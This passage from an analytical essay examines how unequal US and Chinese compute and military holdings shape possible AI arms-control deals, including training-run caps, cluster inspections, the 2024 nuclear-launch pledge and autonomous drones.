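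China's proposals focus on access. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China said all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which plainly include the chip controls. Heffernan reports that in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not join. A country with 20 units has good reason to want rules that let it obtain more, while one with 80 prefers to discuss tests and incidents.

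### Which limits inequality blocks

| Limit | What the leader (80) gives up | What the follower (20) gives up | Effect of unequal holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 60 units | Nothing now | Washington would refuse |
| Freeze | Its growth | Its growth and the hope of parity | Beijing would probably refuse |
| Agreed ratio, such as 60 to 20 | 20 units | The hope of parity | Possible if the follower gets something else |
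| Cap on single runs | Its largest runs | Its largest runs | Acceptable in form, but the leader breaks out faster |
| Shared tests and incident reports | Some secrecy | Some secrecy | Little |

A cap on the size of any single training run has the best chance of agreement among the limits that would bind developers. It doesn't require the two governments to agree on a chip total, so smuggled and rented chips matter less, and both can claim equal treatment. But China would have to trust the United States not to take advantage of its larger stock of chips. Inspecting the largest American clusters would reduce the need for trust. The United States would have to accept these inspections before China acts, or at the same time. Asking China to go first would repeat the sequence that caused the Baruch Plan to fail.

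Both countries' bargaining positions may change over time. Lin reports that analysts expect the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, and that they think Huawei's systems may partly fill the shortage of compute by 2027. A wider gap would strengthen Washington's bargaining position but give it less reason to seek a deal. If Chinese hardware improved enough to threaten the American lead, American officials might find a cap attractive, but Beijing would then have more to lose by accepting one. The best time for a deal would be when both governments expected the balance to stay roughly the same, and neither seems to expect that now.

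### The military balance is unequal too

Pledges about military use can set the same limit for both countries, however many chips each has. A promise that no software will launch a nuclear weapon, for example, sets the limit at zero for both. This is one reason Biden and Xi could make that promise in 2024, when they could not have agreed to limit compute.

But the two countries' armed forces are also unequal, so the same pledge can be riskier for one side than the other. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI counted about 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile at the start of 2025 and about 600 in China's. China's smaller force is more vulnerable to a disarming strike, which gives China more reason to want a fast, automatic response. It accepted the pledge anyway, probably because its leaders value their own control over the weapons more than the minutes automation would save.

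China has part of the advantage in conventional forces. Its navy has more ships than the US Navy, and its factories make most of the world's small commercial drones. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly, with the stated aim of countering China's advantage in numbers. A rule that a person must approve every attack would weaken that response. A ceiling on the number of armed drones would mainly constrain China, which would then be the side with a lead to protect.

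Because each country leads in some fields, negotiators could in principle trade a concession in one field for one in another, as Japan did when it accepted fewer battleships in return for unfortified bases. The United States might accept inspection of its largest clusters if China accepted limits on drones near Taiwan. Neither government has suggested such a deal, and China's compliance would be very hard to verify because drones are far easier to hide than data centres.

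Unequal compute could also weaken the nuclear pledge even if both sides keep it, because better American tracking of mobile missile launchers would make China's smaller nuclear force less secure.
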